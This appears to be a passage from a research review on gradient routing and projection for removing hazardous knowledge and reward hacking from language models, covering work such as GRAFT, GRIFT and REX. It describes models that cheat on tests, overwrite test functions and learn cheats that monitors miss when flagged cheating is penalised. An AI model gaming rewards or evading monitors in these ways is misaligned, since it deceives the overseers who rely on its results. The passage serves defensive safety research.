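Training on labeled wanted text prepares the model for deletion, because the model has to predict that text well without the set-aside weights. The method also masks the gradients of the weights themselves, while Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of activations. This avoids two problems with masking activation gradients, which changes what earlier layers learn and still lets some of the ordinary weights update.

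The researchers tested the effect of missing labels by training a 64-million-weight model on stories in English and Spanish and then deleting its ability in Spanish. To measure leakage, they estimated how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to train on to reach the same loss on Spanish, and divided that by the amount of unlabeled Spanish in the training data. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it did only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was less than 1%. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, since the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, although all of these models are very small.

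In a harder test, the researchers tried to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. An existing classifier labeled each article by topic. This test was more realistic because articles on other topics can also contain biology. The researchers compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. On the related sciences, the masked model's final loss was between those of the two filtered models. It therefore kept some of the related knowledge that the strict filter removed, but learned less biology from those articles than the weakly filtered model did. Masking needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to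 reach the same general performance.

Later retraining did not easily restore the biology knowledge. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it matched an unfiltered model's performance on biology. This took 350 steps with masking, 350 with the strict filter and 325 with the weak one. It took only 50 steps for a model that had learned biology and then undergone RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations of unwanted text. The masked model may have recovered slowly partly because it was slightly weaker overall. A weakly filtered model, stopped early in training to match the masked model's general performance, recovered at the same rate in the later stages of retraining.

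### Several removable modules in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended routing to several kinds of knowledge at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject. A developer could then give a vetted biosecurity laboratory the model with the virology module and remove that module for everyone else.

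On text about a sensitive subject, the shared network and that subject's module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module, and updates the shared weights with a probability the developer sets. On general text, training sometimes activates a random module, so that general performance doesn't depend on which modules are present.

Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. They scored performance as the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss, so a score of 0.5 matches the ordinary model halfway through training. GRAM performed about as well as five separately filtered models on both the subjects it kept and those it removed, using about a fifth of their total training computation.

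In this experiment, the shared weights updated on about half of the batches of sensitive text. If they had learned from those batches as an ordinary model does, much of the knowledge would have remained after the modules were deleted. Much of it did not remain, which is indirect evidence that much of the learning happened in the active modules instead.

Routing again did better than filtering when labels were missing. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data, the score on deleted subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. They suggest that absorption explains the difference but haven't tested it directly. GRAM also kept every module active on unlabeled text, so some of the learning would have gone into removable weights even if the labels had had no effect. In the simplified example above, training without labels would split the behavior evenly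 between c and e, and deletion would still remove half. Comparing GRAM with a version that used no labels would show how much the labels contributed.

LoRA adapters, trained on each subject after the main model had learned only general text, did as well as GRAM when all the labels were present. GRAM did better when several modules were active at once and when half the labels were missing. With half the labels missing, the adapters also scored 0.85.

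The researchers repeated the comparison with models of 50 million to 5 billion weights. Relative to an ordinary model of the same size, removal was more effective in larger models, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. But larger models still did better than smaller ones on the removed subjects. It is also unclear whether the separation would survive the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Roland and colleagues call the work preliminary and say that Anthropic, where two of them work, has not applied it to its production models.

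### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

These methods need to control training before the model learns what they are meant to remove. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to remove knowledge from models that had already learned it. They used mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

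The REX method finds the experts that are more active on hazardous text than on general text, copies them and weakens the originals. Further training on hazardous text updates only the copies, while training on general text excludes the copies. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the copies. The researchers then delete the copies and use RMU to remove any remaining hazardous knowledge.

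The table shows Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would get 25%. The later fine-tuning used ordinary instructions with life-science material removed.

| Model | Score on hazardous biology |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% |
| Copied experts deleted | 62.9% |
| Deleted, then cleaned up | 32.4% |
| Fine-tuned with the copies reattached, which were then deleted again | 42.8% |
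| Fine-tuned without the copies | 63.0% |
| RMU baseline, no new experts | 44.1% |
| RMU baseline after fine-tuning | 78.3% |

Deleting the copied experts alone left most of the knowledge in place, so the cleanup was essential. But the experts did hold a lot of it, because adding them back to the cleaned-up model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. After deletion and cleanup, the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health.

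Jin and colleagues emphasize that the score rose only to 42.8% after fine-tuning. That figure applies to a developer who fine-tunes with the copied experts attached and deletes them before release. The 63.0% figure is more relevant to someone who downloads the public version, which lacks those experts. It is still well below the 78.3% for RMU.

The researchers also tried gradient masking alone on another model, Intern-S2. After deletion but before cleanup, the score was 68.4%, compared with 64.3% for the full method and 83.4% for the original model. Masking keeps new hazardous knowledge out of the original experts but does little to remove what they already contain. Routing is therefore better suited to behaviors the model has not yet learned, as is often the case with reward hacking.

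### How GRAFT routes reward hacking

Ward and colleagues applied routing to reward hacking in a method called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). It uses a monitor that catches some kinds of cheating and consistently misses others. GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor only to decide which weights to update. Subtracting reward whenever the monitor flags a reply would give undetected cheating more reward than detected cheating, so the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

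The original model stays frozen. Ward and colleagues add two equal groups of new neurons to every layer, which they call the retain adapter and the forget adapter. If MLP(x) is the output of the layer's original neurons for input x, the new output is

MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)

where g_R is the retain adapter's contribution and g_F is the forget adapter's. Both start at zero. For the 8-billion-weight Qwen model, the adapters together add about 0.7% to the number of weights.

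Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated the behaviors less well. Two LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix W are both added to it, giving W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If each could be any matrix, the loss would have exactly the same gradient with respect to both, so training on any unflagged example would change both in the same way, which doesn't happen with separate groups of neurons.

Each training step has five parts:

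1. The model attempts problems in the target environment, where cheating pays, with both adapters on.
2. It attempts problems in an anchor environment, where cheating is impossible, with only the retain adapter on.
3. The monitor flags the cheating it can detect in the target environment.
4. The algorithm calculates an advantage for each reply, which measures how much better it scored than other replies to the same problem.
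5. Unflagged replies update both adapters, flagged replies update only the forget adapter, and anchor replies update only the retain adapter.

If U is the set of unflagged replies, F the flagged replies, A the anchor replies and N the total number of replies, the two gradients are

gradient for the retain adapter = (1/N) ∇[loss on U + loss on A]

gradient for the forget adapter = (1/N) ∇[loss on U + 2 × loss on F]

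Each gradient is with respect to that adapter's own weights. The factor of 2 makes up for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without it, the model would learn detected cheating more slowly than undetected cheating, and the monitor would act as a mild penalty. GRAFT also has to modify Adam, whose rescaling would otherwise largely cancel these coefficients.

GRAFT also corrects the advantages by leaving flagged replies out of the average reward. Suppose four replies to a problem consist of two flagged cheats and an honest success, each with a reward of 1, and an honest failure with a reward of 0. The average of all four is 0.75, so the honest replies would get advantages of +0.25 and −0.75 before rescaling. The retain adapter learns only from these two replies, and on balance they would push it away from its current behavior. Leaving out the flagged replies lowers the average to 0.5,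 so the honest replies get +0.5 and −0.5.

Anchor training serves the same purpose as training on text labeled as wanted in Selective Gradient Masking. Without anchor training, the algorithm would never directly train the model in the form the developer plans to deploy.

### Results on Qwen3-8B

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzles from Khalifa and colleagues' experiment. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on worked examples that included a little cheating, and the model then cheated on 4.7% of problems. The monitor detected every case of the crudest kind of cheating but no other kind. The anchor environment used ordinary programming problems.

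| Training method | Share of replies that cheated |
|---|---|
| No intervention | More than half, mostly in the way the monitor catches |
| Reward penalty | About 26%, in a way the monitor misses |
| Two adapters without routing, one then deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT before deletion | Up to 38%, in the way the monitor catches |
| GRAFT after deletion | 1.6% |

The reward penalty eliminated the kind of cheating that the monitor could see, whatever its size. A developer who relied on the monitor might conclude that the model was honest. Ward and colleagues worked out that, of the other methods, such a developer would choose the reward penalty from the visible results.

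After deletion, the GRAFT model solved about 16 percentage points more of the problems than the starting model in a version of the task that made cheating impossible. This matched the best of the other methods. Training only on the anchor problems didn't teach the model to cheat, but it improved puzzle-solving only slightly, so most of the gain came from training in the target environment.

The run without routing is the most useful comparison, because it had the same adapters and ended with the same deletion. Its cheating rate was still 22%, so deleting half the new neurons wasn't enough, and routing was responsible for most of the remaining reduction. The comparison with inoculation prompting is less decisive. Inoculation prompting reduced cheating less than GRAFT when every problem allowed cheating, but worked equally well when only half did. Ward and colleagues also tuned the learning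 rate for GRAFT but not for inoculation prompting.

The model never learned the undetected kinds of cheating during GRAFT training, even before deletion. The experiment shows that routing can keep a model from learning undetected cheating, but it doesn't test whether deletion can remove such cheating once the model has learned it.

### Tests where the model cheats undetected

Ward and colleagues ran that test in six toy environments, training SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, on tasks such as addition, sorting and questions about household objects. In the household task, certain emphatic words earned extra reward, and the monitor detected all but one of them. Penalizing flagged replies taught the model to use the word the monitor missed.

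In some of these environments, the model with both adapters kept using undetected cheats throughout training. Deleting the forget adapter still reduced cheating more than any other method, and task performance stayed above that of the original model. The anchor training was less clean here because it used the same environment with a penalty for flagged replies, which exposed the retain adapter to some cheats the monitor missed.

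The researchers then weakened the monitor by making it randomly miss some of the cheating it could recognize. GRAFT led to less cheating than the reward penalty at every setting, and it often reduced cheating considerably even when the monitor caught only 10% of recognizable cases. Which kinds of cheating the monitor missed could matter more than how many cases it missed. When the researchers swapped the detected and undetected kinds in the addition task, the GRAFT model cheated about 60% of the time. Most of the early cheating in that task had been the detected kind, so the swap probably left the forget adapter with too few examples to learn from.

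Ward and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They trained it on transcripts of other models working on programming tasks over many turns. Half of the transcripts contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. About 44% of the unlabeled transcripts therefore contained cheating, and the anchor examples were a random 1% of the unlabeled transcripts.

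The next test used 99 new tasks and a prompt that told the model to cheat. The GRAFT model didn't cheat on any of them. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30%, and GRAFT without routing cheated on about 80%. GRAFT also solved about as many tasks honestly as the model trained on perfectly filtered data.

Each method had only one training run. With one attempt at each of 99 tasks, a true cheating rate of up to about 3% could easily produce no cases of cheating. Without the prompt to cheat, most methods had cheating rates below about 5%, so the test hardly distinguished them. The version without routing also solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. Ward and colleagues add that refusing to cheat when a user asks for it isn't always desirable, since it can mean ignoring the user's instructions.

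GRAFT did better than perfect filtering, which is surprising because keeping cheating out of the retained weights should at best match never training on it. The explanation may be similar to the overshoot from strong preventative steering. If the forget adapter makes cheating too likely on the honest transcripts, training will push the retain adapter away from cheating to compensate. Deleting the forget adapter would then leave a model that cheats less than it did before training.

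### Three proposed mechanisms

GRAFT doesn't stop undetected cheating from updating the retain adapter, so something else must limit what that adapter learns. Ward and colleagues propose three possible mechanisms:

- **Less exploration.** Once the model earns reward through detected cheating, it has less to gain from discovering another way to cheat.
- **Inoculation.** If the forget adapter already makes undetected cheating likely, examples of it produce smaller updates, as with an inoculation prompt.
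- **Absorption.** The forget adapter already has features related to cheating, so a larger share of each update strengthens those features and less goes to the retain adapter.

Less exploration is consistent with the Qwen3-8B result, in which the undetected kinds of cheating never developed. It can't explain the 32B result, because that came from supervised fine-tuning, which uses a fixed set of examples. It also can't explain the results in the toy environments where the model kept producing undetected cheats.

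Inoculation probably explains some of the effect, but in the 32B experiment GRAFT did better than a frozen adapter trained on cheating in advance. Ward and colleagues take this as a sign that inoculation by a fixed adapter isn't the whole explanation.

Cloud and colleagues count the reduction in errors as part of absorption, while Ward and colleagues call it inoculation and define absorption more narrowly. The example with c and e relies only on inoculation. Every unlabeled update splits evenly between c and e, and c stays small because the gap closes. Evidence that routing works with missing labels therefore doesn't show that absorption in the narrower sense occurs.

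The best direct evidence for it comes from Shilov and colleagues, who measured gradients in their English and Spanish model. They treated all the test examples as unlabeled and found that, relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced much larger updates in the set-aside weights than in the ordinary ones. English text did the reverse. But the ordinary weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so Spanish text was still changing them. The size of an update also doesn't show what the weights learn from it.

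Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern in exploratory experiments on the toy environments but did not find a strong separation, and they describe their evidence for absorption as weak. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* offers some support, reporting that adapters initialized with a steering vector suppressed about 63% of reward hacking without any labels.

### When GRAFT fails

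GRAFT can't teach an honest solution that the model never tries. In a version of the sorting task, the model learned to cheat on every prompt, even those where cheating earned nothing, so it produced no correct solutions for the retain adapter to learn from. Penalizing the detected cheating worked slightly better because it made honest attempts more rewarding by comparison.

Deletion can also remove wanted skills. Unflagged replies update both adapters, so the forget adapter may learn part of the real task. GRAFT often performed worse on the task than a reward penalty. Anchor training helps, but a realistic anchor environment with no opportunity to cheat may be hard to find. Leaving out anchor training made no significant difference on Countdown-Code, but in the toy environments it reduced task performance almost to zero in two cases and below the original model's level in a third.

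The method also fails if the forget adapter learns only the specific cheats that the monitor catches. Ward and colleagues used simple rule-based monitors in their reinforcement learning experiments, and deliberately chose environments in which a reward penalty would teach undetected cheating. They did not measure how often this happens in practice, or test language models as monitors. A developer with several monitors could use some for reward penalties and others for routing.

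### Misbehavior during training

Routing risks letting the model behave badly during training, which successful projection would avoid. GRAFT still rewards cheating and keeps the forget adapter on whenever the model attempts the target task, which is why the Qwen3-8B model cheated so often before deletion.

The behavior can also spread to other tasks. Ward and colleagues tested the model before deletion on other programming problems whose prompts resembled the training environment. On one set, it cheated 39.6% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the starting model and 9.9% after deletion. Its most common method was one that the training puzzles didn't allow. But in four out of five variations with less familiar prompts, the model cheated about as often as the starting model even before deletion.

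A model that can run commands or use the internet, unlike one that only solves arithmetic puzzles, may do damage before the developer deletes the unwanted behavior. Ward and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example of reward hacking with real-world consequences. A developer using GRAFT would therefore need to contain the model during training as if it were already misaligned, and protect every saved copy that still includes the forget adapter.

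## Whether a behavior's gradient direction can be found

Projection can prevent misbehavior during training only if the developer knows which direction to block before the model learns the behavior. Routing only requires the developer to recognize some examples of the behavior when they appear.

### Ways to estimate a direction

The most common method, also used to compute persona vectors, contrasts examples with and without the trait. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) applies it to guard models, which classify text as harmful or harmless. It uses the difference between the model's average activations on the two kinds of text as the main direction of a safety subspace, which is computed once from the starting model and kept fixed. The method needs no prior training run, but it assumes that the model already represents the trait, that the two sets of examples differ only in the trait,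 and that training will strengthen the trait along the same direction.

A developer can also compare a model's weights before and after training. *LoX* (2025) takes the weight change from safety training and treats its largest singular directions as the safety subspace, much as Deng and colleagues did with clean reinforcement learning. To find an unwanted behavior this way, a developer would have to let a spare copy of the model learn it. The method assumes that the largest weight changes produce the behavior, rather than the writing style or anything else the same data taught, and that the real training run will change the weights in the same directions.

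The most direct way to find the direction is to compute gradients on examples of the behavior. *GradShield* (2026) classifies a training example as harmful if the resulting weight update would point against the gradient of a safety score. To save computation, it uses a single test example for the safety score and computes gradients on the model before fine-tuning. These shortcuts assume that the early gradient remains informative later in training and that a few examples can represent the whole behavior.

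### How accurate the direction must be

If a developer's estimate v of the direction in which training would teach the behavior has cosine similarity c with the true direction, projecting v out of the gradient removes only a fraction c² of the movement toward the behavior.

If the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the behavior's true gradient direction, projecting it out leaves 36% of the movement along the true direction. With a constant gradient, the model would still learn the behavior, in about 2.8 times as many steps. Removing 99% of the movement requires a cosine of 0.995.

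### Whether different bad data share a direction

A developer could reuse one direction if every emergently misaligned model shared it. Soligo and colleagues argued for something like this in 2025. They extracted misalignment directions from models trained on different bad data and found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues dispute that the result is general. The earlier datasets all consisted of people asking for advice, so Li and colleagues added insecure code and rewrote two of the other datasets as code without changing their content.

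The table gives the average similarities across layers. The last column gives c², the fraction of movement along one direction that blocking the other would remove.

| Model | Training data compared | Cosine similarity | Range across layers | c² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 | 59% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 | 0.2% |
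| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and odd tastes in art and music | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and odd tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 | 1% |

The fifth row is the most troubling for projection, because the two datasets give the same bad advice and differ only in format.

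Li and colleagues then removed directions from the activations of the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice:

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The medical model's own direction | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's direction | 15.28% |

Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model more than tripled its misalignment. The low cosine similarity doesn't explain this, since removing a direction unrelated to misalignment should have little effect on it. Perhaps the insecure-code direction also carried something that limited the medical model's misalignment. The comparison has no random direction as a control, so removing any strong direction from that layer might also do similar damage. The test edited a finished model and didn't change its training, but it shows that removing a misalignment direction found with one dataset can increase misalignment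 in a model trained on another.

However, a direction can also be found without a misaligned model. Nadaf's persona subspace came from prompts given to the original model, and projecting it out of the activations during fine-tuning prevented misalignment completely. Li and colleagues' results give a reason for caution about relying on prompts, because misalignment was more closely related to the training data in trained models than in prompted ones. In four models trained on insecure code, answers were less evil the further a question was from the training data in the original model's activations, with an average rank correlation of −0.75. When the original models were prompted to be evil instead, the average correlation was only −0.08.

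A developer can calculate the distance before training, so it could help choose the prompts that a method such as GPM should protect. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, it predicted which questions would produce evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 at the best layer for each combination. However, it doesn't provide a direction to block. Li and colleagues did find a direction in the original model's activations that predicted how small changes in wording would affect misalignment, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but they needed the misaligned model's scores on hundreds of questions to fit it.

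### Steering vectors as detectors of reward hacking

Reward hacking is a harder case than a persona because a hack and an honest solution can answer the same problem. A 2026 experiment tested whether contrasting the two can distinguish them. Qwen3-4B solved programming problems in an environment where it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. The researcher built steering vectors from pairs of hacked and honest solutions, then measured how well each vector picked out hacks among the model's own attempts.

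How well v distinguishes hacks from honest solutions also matters for projection. If both have equally large gradient components along v, projecting out v removes as much learning of honest solutions as of hacks.

The scores below combine precision (the share of flagged attempts that are hacks) with recall (the share of hacks flagged), giving more weight to precision. A perfect score is 1. The researcher used a vector contrasting vampires with werewolves as a placebo, and fitted the vector in the last row using the true labels.

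| Examples behind the vector | Residual stream | Weight gradients | Inside the LoRA adapter | Adapter output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written pairs | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Pairs written by the model | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Placebo pairs | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Attempts with true labels | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

No vector made without labels reached 0.5. In the weight gradients, which a projection would act on, the best of these vectors scored only slightly higher than the vampire comparison. Even using the true labels gave only 0.57 there, so better example pairs would probably not be enough.

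In an earlier version of the experiment, routing with the hacking vector cut the hacking rate from 0.323 to zero. This would have looked like strong evidence for steering vectors, but routing with the vampire vector, the placebo, also cut the rate to zero. A random direction left it at 0.094. To save time, the researcher had inserted ready-made hacks into the early training batches but no ready-made honest solutions. The vectors could therefore have worked by separating the inserted text from the model's own, without detecting hacking.

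The researcher then dropped the routing step and used the contrast only to initialize an adapter. One half started out oriented toward hacking and the other half away from it, in the hope that the first half would absorb the hacking. Deleting that half after training lowered the hacking rate from 52.9% to 19.5%, and the remaining model solved 17% of the problems. But with the orientations swapped, the final model had a hacking rate of 22% and solved 15%. Each evaluation used only 32 problems, so the hacking rates of the two final models differ by less than one answer. The initialization may have helped, but these results are little evidence that the hacking direction was responsible.

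### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, had more success by looking for groups among gradients instead of choosing a direction in advance. Their method, GRIFT, selects the five layers where the model's representations change most and attaches small LoRA adapters. It then computes the gradient that training on reasoning the model has already written would produce, compresses it to 1,024 numbers and scales it to length one, so only its direction counts.

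A standard clustering algorithm divides these fingerprints into two groups. A strong language model reads the 16 examples nearest each group's center and labels one group as hacking. This takes far fewer labels than training a classifier, and the language model doesn't need to be told what the loophole is.

The researchers tested GRIFT on math and programming problems whose prompts contained a disguised answer, and on multiple-choice logic puzzles where the model could guess. To find which math and programming solutions relied on the disguised answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked which solutions became wrong.

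GRIFT had an F1 score, which weighs precision and recall equally, of around 80% on programming and logic. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 10% and 40%. TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can give the rewarded answer, scored about 60% on both. The researchers also compared gradients with activations on the math problems:

| Training step | Gradient clusters | Activation clusters | Linear classifier on activations |
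|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

Gradients did better in the early steps, when a developer could still intervene. The linear classifier is a poor comparison because, even with labels, it did worse than unsupervised clustering of the same activations. The clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size, so by step 20, when more than 90% of the rewarded answers were hacks, it no longer separated the few honest answers from the rest.

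GRIFT therefore works only after hacking has begun and before it takes over. That is early enough to label examples for a router or a filter, but a projection meant to prevent hacking from starting would need its direction sooner. Wang and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning early, used GRIFT to filter the model's solutions, and fine-tuned the model on those that appeared honest. True accuracy on math rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% when the model was fine-tuned on randomly selected correct answers and 48.4% for a model trained without the leak.

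### Gradients before and after misalignment

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested the timing directly, using emergent misalignment. They scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code by how similar each example's gradient was to the gradients of harmful answers that misaligned models had given to ordinary questions. The AUC is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so 0.5 is chance.

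| Model used to compute the gradients | Before insecure-code training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |

In the Mistral model, the connection between insecure code and harmful answers is absent before training and clear afterward. A developer who blocked steps toward harmful answers would therefore have had little to block at the start, even with the right answers for computing the gradient. The constraint could still take effect later if the developer kept recomputing the gradient as the connection formed.

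The test may have missed a weak early signal because, to save computation, it used only the last four transformer blocks and heavily compressed each gradient. The small average difference behind an AUC of 0.552 could also add up over thousands of examples. The signal was specific to the model. When the misaligned Qwen model computed gradients for the misaligned Mistral model's harmful answers, the AUC fell to 0.247, so the gradients for secure code usually resembled those for the harmful answers more than the gradients for insecure code did.

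The same scoring worked better on a broader problem. Reddy and colleagues searched Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples, for those whose gradients most resembled the gradients of unsafe responses. They computed the gradients with a small Qwen model that hadn't been trained on any of the examples. Removing the top 20% of examples lowered the success rate of automatically optimized jailbreaks on one Qwen model from 47.7% to 37.0%. Removing examples chosen by a language model that judged their text lowered it only to 47.3%. Results on Llama and Olmo models were similar, so gradients from a model that hasn't yet been trained on the data can contain useful information about general safety damage.

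The gradients were less good at separating harmful training examples from safe ones on the same topic. The filter removed about 40% of two subsets devoted to safety, twice the average rate, and some of the removed examples were plain refusals of harmful requests. On Llama 3.2 1B, removing 20% of the data lowered the jailbreak rate from 38.0% to 30.3%, but removing 40% brought it back up to 39.0%, probably because the filter was then discarding data that made the model safer. A projection along the same gradients might likewise prevent a model from learning to refuse harmful requests.

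### Whether safety has its own subspace

An alternative is to find and protect the directions that support good behavior. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether such directions are separate from those for useful skills. In five Llama and Qwen models, they took candidate subspaces from the weight changes produced by general alignment training or by fine-tuning on safe responses alone.

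They then fine-tuned each model on math problems with 20% harmful examples mixed in. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised math accuracy from 74% to 81% and the average harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.30 to 1.96. Removing the part of the weight change that lay in the main alignment directions reduced both harmfulness and math accuracy. If safety had its own subspace, this should have reduced harmfulness while preserving the gain in math. Removing these directions also reduced math accuracy more than removing random ones did, with no extra reduction in harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the main alignment directions strongly affect whatever the model is learning, good or bad.

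They also compared the subspaces directly. In the aligned models, the harmful weight change overlapped more with the useful one than with the change from alignment training. This comparison is less informative than it looks because it ignores sign. A weight change and its reverse span the same subspace, so two changes could overlap completely and still have opposite effects. A method such as SafeGrad, which projects only when two gradients conflict, depends on the sign.

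*Safety at One Shot* reports more encouraging results using gradients from actual refusals. The gradient from one general refusal overlapped with the gradient from a set of them by 0.75 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 means identical subspaces. The choice of example still mattered. After harmful fine-tuning, training on one general refusal lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance with harmful requests from 95.2% to zero, but training on a refusal to help with malware lowered it only to 16.4%.

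These findings are compatible, because a subspace can be small and still overlap with useful learning. Ponkshe and colleagues also took their subspaces from training that turned a raw language model into one that answers questions, which teaches much more than safety, whereas a refusal gradient is narrower. SafeGrad's near-zero cosine similarity on clean data suggests that the refusal gradient interferes little with ordinary tasks. However, refusals are unusually uniform, and most use almost the same words. There are many more ways to cheat on a test, so one example of cheating is probably less informative about the rest.

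### What labeling errors do to each method

If the direction comes from flagged examples, its accuracy depends on the monitor that flags them. Suppose hacking and honest solutions are equally common and push the model in perpendicular directions. The total update is (1, 1), where the first entry is hacking. The developer blocks the average update from flagged examples.

- If every flag is correct, the blocked direction is (1, 0) and the update becomes (0, 1). Only the honest learning remains.
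- If a fifth of the flags are false alarms, the flagged average is (0.8, 0.2) and the update becomes (−0.18, 0.71). The model loses 29% of its honest learning.
- If half are false alarms, the flagged average points the same way as the total update, and the model learns nothing.

Real detectors can fall in the middle of this range. In GRIFT's hacking group on the math problems, 36% of the solutions at step 5 were honest. At that rate, the projection in this example would remove two-thirds of the honest learning.

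Subtracting the average update of the unflagged examples can help. If p is the share of hacks among flagged examples, q is the share among unflagged ones, and flagging errors are random, the difference between the averages is (p − q)(h − c), where h and c are the average updates from hacks and clean solutions. Random errors shorten this vector but don't change its direction. But subtraction fails in the example above, where h − c is (1, −1). This is at right angles to (1, 1), so the projection would remove nothing and the model would learn to hack. Subtraction works when a hack's update is a clean solution's update plus something extra. Contrasting pairs rely on the same assumption.

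Random misses do much less damage to a projection. If the monitor catches only a random tenth of the hacks, the average gradient over those it catches is noisier but points in the same direction. The projection then applies to every update, including those from hacks the monitor missed.

A router handles each example separately, so misses matter more and false alarms less. In the earlier simplified model of routing, flagged examples update only the removable weights and unflagged ones update both parts equally. If the monitor flags a share r of the hacks, the fraction of the behavior left after deletion is

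(1 − r)/(2 − r)

This is 9% when the monitor catches 90% of the hacks, 33% when it catches 50%, and 44% when it catches 20%. GRAFT did better than this on Qwen3-32B with only 20% of the hacks labeled, perhaps because of absorption.

The same formula describes false alarms if r is the share of honest examples flagged by mistake. With no false alarms, half of the wanted skill ends up in the retained weights. With 10% false alarms, this falls only to 47%. Anchor training can also rebuild some of what deletion removes. Tests of routing have mostly varied the number of missing labels, so there is little evidence on whether false alarms are this harmless.

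These calculations assume random errors. Ward and colleagues note that they chose the labeled hacks at random in the Qwen3-32B experiment, whereas a real monitor's mistakes depend on context. Suppose a monitor catches one kind of hack but always misses another, whose updates are at right angles to those of the first. A projection based on the flagged hacks would not block the second kind at all, however many examples the developer collected. In the simplified model, a router would still send half of the second kind to the removable weights, and more if the two kinds shared features.

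## Whether the block holds as training continues

Even a well-chosen block can weaken during training. The optimizer may change the update after the projection, so that the weights keep moving in the blocked direction. Or the weights may stop moving in that direction, but the behavior grows anyway because the direction no longer describes it.

### How curvature gets around a fixed direction

Suppose a model has two weights, and the strength of an unwanted behavior is

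b(w) = w₁ + w₂²

Both weights start at zero. The gradient of b is (1, 2w₂), which is (1, 0) at the start, so blocking this direction holds w₁ at zero and leaves w₂ free to change. If training on the wanted task then moves w₂ to 1, b rises to 1 even though the block has held and w₁ is still zero. The first-order guarantee covers only the first small move in w₂, which had almost no effect on b.

By this point the gradient of b is (1, 2), so w₂ affects the behavior twice as strongly as w₁, and the stored direction no longer matches the gradient. If the developer recomputed the direction before every step, training could move only at right angles to the current gradient. It could still raise w₂ to 1, but w₁ would have to fall at the same time, and b would stay close to zero. The table gives the final value of b when w₂ goes from 0 to 1 in equal steps.

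| When the developer recomputes the direction | 10 steps of 0.1 | 100 steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Every ten steps | 1 | 0.1 |
| Every step | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Smaller steps don't reduce the leak if the direction is fixed. When the direction is recomputed during training, the leak depends on how far the weights move before it is recomputed again. The leak also grows with curvature. If b were w₁ + 11w₂², every number in the table would be 11 times as large. Guo and colleagues estimated a similar increase in curvature in one part of a model's final layer after harmless fine-tuning, so a step size that is safe early in training may not be safe later.

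Linear regression doesn't have this problem, because the gradient of a linear model's prediction is its input. The input doesn't depend on the weights, so a stored direction stays accurate as they change. Peng and colleagues point out that the projection formula for linear regression extends to deep networks one layer at a time. Each layer is linear in its own weights, but the network as a whole is not.

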